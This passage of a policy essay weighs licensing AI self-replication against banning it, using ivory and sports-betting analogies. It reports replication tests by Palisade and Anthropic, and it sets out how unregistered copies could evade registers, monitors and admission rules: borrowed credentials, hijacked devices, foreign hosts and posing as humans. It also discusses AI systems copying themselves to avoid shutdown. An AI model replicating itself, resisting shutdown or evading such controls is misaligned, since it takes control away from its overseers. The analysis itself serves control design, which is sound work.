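The 2026 version of the study by Baker and colleagues reports that the effects were concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Sports Gambling Disaster*, which cites an earlier version, says credit card debt rose by about 8% in low-savings households and the risk of an overdraft by 24%. Legal bookmakers are presumably safer to deal with than illegal ones, but losing money on a licensed app still leaves bettors poorer.

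### Would a licence make copying respectable?

Besides bringing law-abiding companies back to self-started copying after a ban, a licence might change what developers build. Developers would have little commercial reason to make models good at starting and managing copies under an outright ban, but a licence would make this skill a selling point. A model with the skill could also use it to make unregistered copies. I think legal copying is more likely to increase illegal copying in this way than through any change in public taste.

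Few people would notice an AI copy at work, so using one would do less to advertise copying than wearing an ivory amulet does to advertise ivory. Legality also does not always make something attractive, since new heroin use in Zurich fell while methadone treatment was available.

Changes in AI developers' safety policies may be a sign that they already see self-replication as more normal. *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* (Live in the Future, 2026) claims that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave self-replication less weight as their models got better at it. According to the article, Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy treated self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By late 2024 it had become a "checkpoint" that did not automatically tighten safeguards, and in February 2026 version 3.0 dropped it from the relevant thresholds. The article also says that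 OpenAI reclassified self-replication as a research topic, so a model's ability to self-replicate would not prevent its release.

In tests by Palisade Research, a security lab, the success rate of Anthropic's best model at replication rose from about 6% in May 2025 to 81% a year later. Palisade told the models to replicate and gave them deliberately weak targets, and Anthropic's models copied another developer's open-weight model rather than their own weights.

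The website's own dates don't support its claim that the two trends moved in near-perfect lockstep. Anthropic's change to a checkpoint came before the first test result, and the article gives no date for OpenAI's change. Only the February 2026 revision clearly falls within the year of rapid improvement.

The article also doesn't quote either company's reasons, which determine whether the changes count as normalisation. It would be a clear case if a company stopped worrying about replication because its customers found it useful, but not if it moved the same worry to another heading, such as breaking into computers. Live in the Future attributes the changes to commercial incentives, because the skills that let a model replicate also make it valuable, but this is the website's inference.

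Even if the account is right, the policies changed without any licensing scheme, so the changes aren't evidence that a licence normalises copying. They may instead support licensing, because a company can rewrite its own thresholds but not a copy limit set by law.

### Who would profit from a higher copy limit?

Cloud providers and AI companies would gain most from a higher limit, because they charge for the computing that copies use. At $22 an hour per copy, the cost in Anthropic's nine-agent experiment, 10,000 more copies running day and night would bring in about $1.9 billion a year. Auditors who charged per copy would also gain, as would a government that taxed copies. Legal sports betting has brought US states more than $12 billion in tax since 2018, according to Miller, so those states have a reason to protect it.

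Licensed businesses lobby for tougher enforcement as well as looser rules. Miller asked Congress to reconsider a federal tax on legal bets, and he also asked for a stronger crackdown on illegal operators. AI companies that had paid for registration would likewise want the authorities to pursue competitors who hadn't. Some might even oppose raising the copy limit if they already held most of the places and wanted to keep newcomers out.

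Miller complains mainly about prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, including sports results. These markets operate under a federal financial regulator rather than the states' betting rules. He says one of them, Kalshi, advertised "sports betting legal in all 50 states" and handled more than $47 billion in trades in the first months of 2026. Miller represents Kalshi's competitors, but the example shows how a second legal channel with looser rules can undermine the first. If one country offered cheap registration with few audits, companies could register their AI copies there and run them anywhere that accepted that country's register.

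A legislature could reduce the pressure by deciding in advance what would justify a higher limit, such as two years of good audit results. It should also avoid funding the regulator through a fee on each copy, since the regulator's budget would then grow with the number of copies it approved.

### Forged and borrowed registrations

A digitally signed credential would be hard to forge, because the forger would need the registrar's secret key, but sharing a real one would be much easier. Chinese ivory dealers could reuse an ID card only for a carving that looked similar, whereas two AI copies can be exactly alike. If 5% of 10,000 registered copies each shared a credential with ten hidden copies, the register would still list 10,000 copies and miss the 5,000 hidden ones.

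Legal copying also slows inspection. In the earlier example of 10,000 registered copies and 600 illegal ones, only about one in 18 self-started copies would be illegal, so a cloud provider would have to check many innocent customers to find each illegal one.

A digital register has defences that the ivory cards lacked, such as short-lived credentials and limits that hidden copies would have to share. The registrar could also flag any credential that two machines used at once, although hidden copies could avoid detection by sending all their requests through one machine.

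Using legal copies as cover for illegal ones would make little difference to hobbyists, who are already unlikely to be detected at home. It would be most useful to a company exceeding its copy limit or a criminal renting machines from a cloud provider, because the provider might otherwise notice the extra copies.

### Copying that is already normal

Supporters of a register can reply that these dangers mostly depend on a ban already being in place. International trade in ivory had been banned for nearly two decades before the 2008 sale, so approving China as a buyer sent a new signal. Ordinary AI copying carries no such stigma, and businesses already advertise agents that start sub-agents. Requiring registration would add cost, inspection and a limit to copying that now mostly has none of these.

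This is a good reply if a licence is introduced today. Illegal copies could still use registrations issued to legal ones, but there is no ban that the register would make harder to enforce. The companies that would lobby for a higher limit can already lobby against any limit. If a ban came first and lasted for years, the ivory sale would be a much closer precedent.

The reply works less well for kinds of copying that are still rare, such as an agent moving onto machines its operator doesn't control. A licence covering these could make them look safe and give developers a reason to support them. A regulator could avoid this by registering ordinary sub-agents on audited hosts while still forbidding copying onto outside machines.

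## What could a licence do about copies made outside it?

A licence gives regulators little direct control over unregistered copies, because auditors can't inspect them and they have no registration to cancel. At most, it can slow their growth, mainly through the admission rule, under which businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This rule would do little about copies on stolen machines. A government could also combine the rule with a ban.

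### What AI systems can do today

In tests, AI models have installed working models on other computers without human help, but researchers had made those computers easy to enter. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes May 2026 tests in which the best model succeeded 81% of the time and a successful copy could repeat the process on another machine. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results would look less frightening with even moderate monitoring, because sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked computer is easy to notice.

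Small models may be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by two members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Zhou and Freeman expect the spread to be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, but hard to stop because there would be no central point to shut off.

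The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments behind this conclusion. In the first, a small model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the second, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour.

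In the third experiment, which tested spreading, the researchers simulated eight devices on a network and left an entry point open on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, installed a working model on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other.

Blycha and colleagues cite this as a case of a model spreading to every device, but GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model instead of copying itself, because its own weights take up over a terabyte and would not fit on the devices. No other open-weight model in the tests completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so none that was small enough for cheap devices could manage the whole process alone.

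Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study interesting but found in it "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, where a copy would have far more computing power.

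Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices) at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that the threat is less new than it looks. Criminals built the Mirai botnet, which disrupted much of the internet in 2016, out of routers and cameras, but people had to adapt it to each new type of device. Bailey expects AI to take over some of that work, although he doubts that Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. If he is right, AI would make illegal copying easier for criminals well before any AI system spread for reasons of its own.

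*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on whether their tests measured the right thing and would hold outside the laboratory. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality of the evidence and not the probability of the event. It found only two studies of autonomous replication, with conflicting results, and so called that evidence "speculative". The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, before the Palisade and Anthropic tests. It adds that realistic proof may never be available for the most dangerous abilities, because responsible researchers can't release a self-spreading AI onto the internet to test it.

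The newer tests are good evidence that the ability is improving, but weaker evidence about whether a system would use it unprompted, because Palisade's models were following instructions.

### Why growth matters more than the starting number

A licence might persuade many owners of illegal copies to register them, but this gain may not last if the remaining copies can multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 illegal copies and the number doubles every 30 days. If owners register 40% of them, the remaining 600 grow back to 1,000 in 30 × log₂(1,000 / 600), or about 22 days. The number of illegal copies then keeps growing as it would have without the licence, but about 22 days later.

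| Policy | Illegal copies after 360 days |
|---|---|
| No action | 4.1 million |
| Remove 40% on the first day | 2.5 million |
| Remove 90% on the first day | 410,000 |
| Remove none, but slow growth so that copies double every 60 days | 64,000 |
| Remove none, but stop growth | 1,000 |

Real copies would eventually run short of machines, so the larger figures are not forecasts. Until then, even removing nine-tenths of the copies would delay their growth by only about 100 days.

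Winning over 40% of hobbyists would have a much more lasting effect, because a hobbyist normally gains a copy only when he starts one. The displacement test, which compares the harm of legal and illegal copies over a fixed period, therefore works well for copies that people make one at a time, but for copies that make further copies, its result depends on the period the regulator chooses.

A licence could lose its early reduction in illegal copies if it gave developers a reason to build models that are better at copying. If it removed 40% of illegal copies but shortened the time they take to double from 30 days to 27, then after about 200 days there would be more illegal copies than if the government had done nothing.

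### How the admission rule would slow copying

Blycha and colleagues compare registering an agent with registering a company, a car or a ship. Companies cannot trade, and cars cannot use public roads, until they are registered. Registration identifies somebody who has to answer for later accidents, though it doesn't prevent all of them.

Under their version of the rule, an agent would present its credential whenever it dealt with a participating business. An unregistered copy could not have a valid credential of its own, so a cloud provider would refuse to rent it a server, and a customer would refuse to buy its work. Operators could build the check into software that supervises their agents. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform already confines agents to isolated environments, and Blycha and colleagues suggest that such software could block messages from any outside agent without a valid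 registration.

They argue that each business that adopts the rule leaves unregistered copies with less money, data and computing power. A simple model can show when this would be enough to make the copies decline. Let a be the daily growth rate of illegal copies with full access to resources, r the share of copies that the authorities remove each day, and g the share of resources that the rule closes to them. If growth falls in proportion to g, then:

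daily change = a × (1 − g) − r

The number of copies falls when g is greater than 1 − r / a. Suppose copies could grow by 10% a day, which means doubling in about a week, and the authorities remove 4% a day. The threshold for g is then 1 − 4 / 10, or 60%.

| Share of resources closed | Daily change in illegal copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +6% | Doubles in 12 days |
| 30% | +3% | Doubles in 23 days |
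| 50% | +1% | Doubles in 70 days |
| 60% | 0% | Stays level |
| 80% | −2% | Halves in 34 days |

In this model, a rule that closed half of the resources would slow growth a great deal but would not stop it. If the authorities removed 6% of copies a day, closing 40% of resources would be enough to stop growth. If the removal rate stayed at its original level but copies could double every three days, which is growth of about 26% a day, the rule would have to close about 85% of resources.

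Blycha and colleagues say that AULA reduces harm more as the proportion of registered agents rises, but that proportion is a poor guide to whether the number of illegal copies is falling. If 90% of agents had registered but only 30% of resources were behind a registration check, the number of illegal copies in the example would still grow by 3% a day. A regulator would learn more by counting the cloud providers, banks and data sellers that refuse unregistered agents, and by sending test agents to see whether they do.

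Their argument for starting early is stronger. An agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier acts, and illegal copies may multiply in the meantime. If their number grew by 6% a day, a 90-day delay would leave about 190 times as many.

### Stolen machines, private hardware and foreign hosts

The model assumes that closing off 60% of resources cuts growth by 60%, which is probably optimistic. A copy that can't rent a server may break into one instead, without presenting a credential. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a device, and leave that problem to network security. Special hardware in drones, vehicles and robots could keep an intruder from using the device's credential or making the device do things its owner had not permitted, but it would not stop the intruder from running a model on the processor.

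Suppose half of the copies' growth depends on rented machines and half on stolen ones. If every cloud provider adopted the rule, g would reach only 50%, and the number of copies would still rise by 1% a day. In this example, once theft accounts for more than 40% of growth, the number of copies can't decline even if every honest business adopts the rule. Zhou and Freeman's scenario of models spreading through hijacked household devices is close to the worst case for the admission rule, because those models don't need to rent machines and may not need a bank account.

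A licence's effect on copies made outside it would depend on which resources those copies need. If every copy had to pay for something, shutting unlicensed copies out of the payment system might stop their numbers growing, even if they could still get plenty of computing power. Blocking payments would have no effect if a copy could run on a hijacked television box without paying for anything.

Private hardware is less worrying when a person controls it. A hobbyist with an unregistered copy at home doesn't have to satisfy a host, but his copy can't buy a second computer unless he lets it spend his money. The rule mostly gives him a reason to register, since an unregistered agent couldn't shop or book travel for him. A criminal could get around the rule by opening accounts in his own name and passing the agent's work off as his own.

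An AI system might try the same trick by posing as a person. *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the component skills of replication that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2025, included a task to fool an identity check. Models at that time could not perform every component, but they have improved a great deal since. An admission rule that applied only to customers who identify themselves as agents would be easy to evade, so businesses would need to verify their human customers too, which would make the rule much more intrusive than a register of agents sounds.

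Foreign hosts are a more familiar problem. Suppose participating countries have 80% of the world's rentable computing. By the formula, closing that share to illegal copies should make their number decline, since 80% is above the threshold. But the copies can rent machines abroad, and they would face no shortage until the remaining 20% began to fill up. If that 20% had room for a million copies, 1,000 copies growing at 6% a day would take about four months to fill it. Participating banks could help by refusing payments to hosts that don't check their customers, although this might not affect a host that accepted cryptocurrency.

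A licensing rule would work best against copies that depend on somebody else's model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that the identity of an agent built with software such as OpenClaw can fit in text files of about 50 kilobytes. It treats these agents as an easier route to replication than moving model weights, which are enormous and which some companies guard. Such an agent can reach another machine with hardly any traffic for a monitor to notice, but if it relies on a hosted model, it still needs access to that model through a company. The company could demand a credential and cut off the whole family of copies at once. A copy that switched to an open-weight model on a hijacked server would escape this control.

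### Would the rule work as well under a ban?

A ban on AI systems starting copies of themselves would still let people start copies. A government could require people to register those copies and tell businesses, including cloud providers and banks, to refuse all others. SAGA, a system in which only people can register agents, already works much like this. Unregistered copies would be shut out of the same businesses as under a licence, and the growth model would be the same.

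Most of the benefit that Blycha and colleagues claim for registration therefore comes from the admission rule, not from permission to copy. A licence would add to that benefit only if making self-started copying legal led the rule to close off more resources.

There is some reason to expect such an extra effect. Under a ban, a company whose agents start useful sub-agents could not register them, however careful it was. A cloud provider that turned away every such company would lose honest customers, so it might be tempted not to look closely. Under a licence, those customers could register, and the provider would lose less business by refusing the rest. Enforcement might also improve if police no longer had to pursue companies for harmless copies.

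A licence could also weaken the admission rule by giving unregistered copies more credentials to borrow. Suppose the rule closed 55% of resources to illegal copies under a ban, and 65% under a licence because compliance would be easier. Illegal copies would grow by 0.5% a day under the ban and shrink by 0.5% a day under the licence. But if borrowed credentials reopened 15% of all resources, the licence would close only 50%, and illegal copies would grow by 1% a day. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear which would be larger.

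An unsure government could first adopt the register and the admission rule for copies that people start, and decide about self-started copies later. It would then know how many businesses enforced the rule before relying on them to contain a larger population of copies.

### Limits on unmonitored chips

A government could also control computing power. It could require owners of powerful AI chips to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor, and limit how many of them anyone may run elsewhere. ControlAI's proposed compute licence would do part of this.

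The admission rule takes effect only when a copy asks for something. The main advantage of monitoring chips is that it might reveal a hijacked server doing unexplained work, even if the intruder never rented, bought or sold anything.

| Where an unregistered copy runs | Admission rule | Limit on unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|
| A rented cloud server | The provider can refuse it, unless it poses as a person | Monitors may notice it even if the customer lied |
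| A hijacked data-centre server | Does not prevent the break-in | Monitors may notice the extra work |
| Hijacked television boxes | Restricts only dealings with businesses | No effect, because the chips are too weak to be covered |
| A powerful home computer | Restricts only dealings with businesses | Depends on how low the limit is |
| A host in a country outside the scheme | Little effect, unless banks block payments | Little effect, unless exporters restrict chip sales |

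Chip limits are most useful against large models. For example, holding GLM-5.2's uncompressed weights in fast memory would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A limit of eight such chips outside monitored facilities would make the model hard to run in secret, although owners could compress it with some loss of quality.

Smaller models already need much less hardware. In Palisade's tests, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters ran on a single data-centre chip and replicated in a third of attempts. A limit of eight chips would not affect it. As small models improve, a government would have to keep lowering the limit to get the same protection, and would eventually have to regulate gaming computers. The limit would also not cover chips that people already own, unless the government made them register or surrender those chips.

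Chip limits and the admission rule cover different gaps, so a government could reasonably use both. Neither deals well with hijacked household devices, where the obvious remedy is better security. Requiring manufacturers to ship devices without known weaknesses, and to keep updating them, would slow ordinary botnets as well as AI copies, so it would be useful even if self-replicating AI turned out not to be a serious threat.

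### Would an AI system take a legal route?

An agent that needs help with a job would probably register its copies if registration were quick, much as people choose streaming over piracy when streaming is convenient. It would gain nothing from hiding the copies, and registered ones could deal with more businesses. If registration were slow, an agent with a morning deadline might make an unregistered copy because that was the fastest way to do what its user asked.

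Registration would not help a system that wants a copy so that people can't shut it down, because a court can cancel a registered copy. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation in AI systems as weakly plausible, based on a few studies in narrow experimental settings.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe a prisoner's dilemma between people and powerful AI systems. People may want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from theirs, and the system may try to disempower them first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would let the two sides trade, so each would have future gains to lose by attacking.

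A licensing scheme could let an AI system earn money and pay for a registered copy through a human sponsor. This might also allow fines to work as a deterrent, since a government can't fine a system that owns nothing.

A registered copy would deter a system from making unregistered ones only if the system expected to lose the registered copy when caught. Suppose the system values a surviving unregistered copy at 100 units and an attempt to make one has a 20% chance of success, so the attempt is worth 20 units to it. If it would lose a registered copy worth 50 units when caught, the attempt is still worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above 40%. A legal route is therefore no substitute for enforcement, because without detection the system could have both copies. A system that expects people to shut it down tomorrow has no future gains to lose, so even certain detection would not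 deter it.

The proposal also assumes that AI systems have fairly stable goals and respond to incentives roughly as people do. Current models can behave very differently after small changes to their instructions, so one copy might not keep a bargain made with another. If each copy could own property and make contracts, a system could add parties to a deal by copying itself, and a court would have to decide whether punishing one copy harmed the others at all.

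The hardest objection to answer is that an AI system with enough copies might no longer need human cooperation. Trade appeals to both sides only while conflict would harm both. Property rights could make that happen sooner, because a system with its own money could pay people to rent machines for it. Those machines are among the resources that the admission rule is meant to keep out of its reach.
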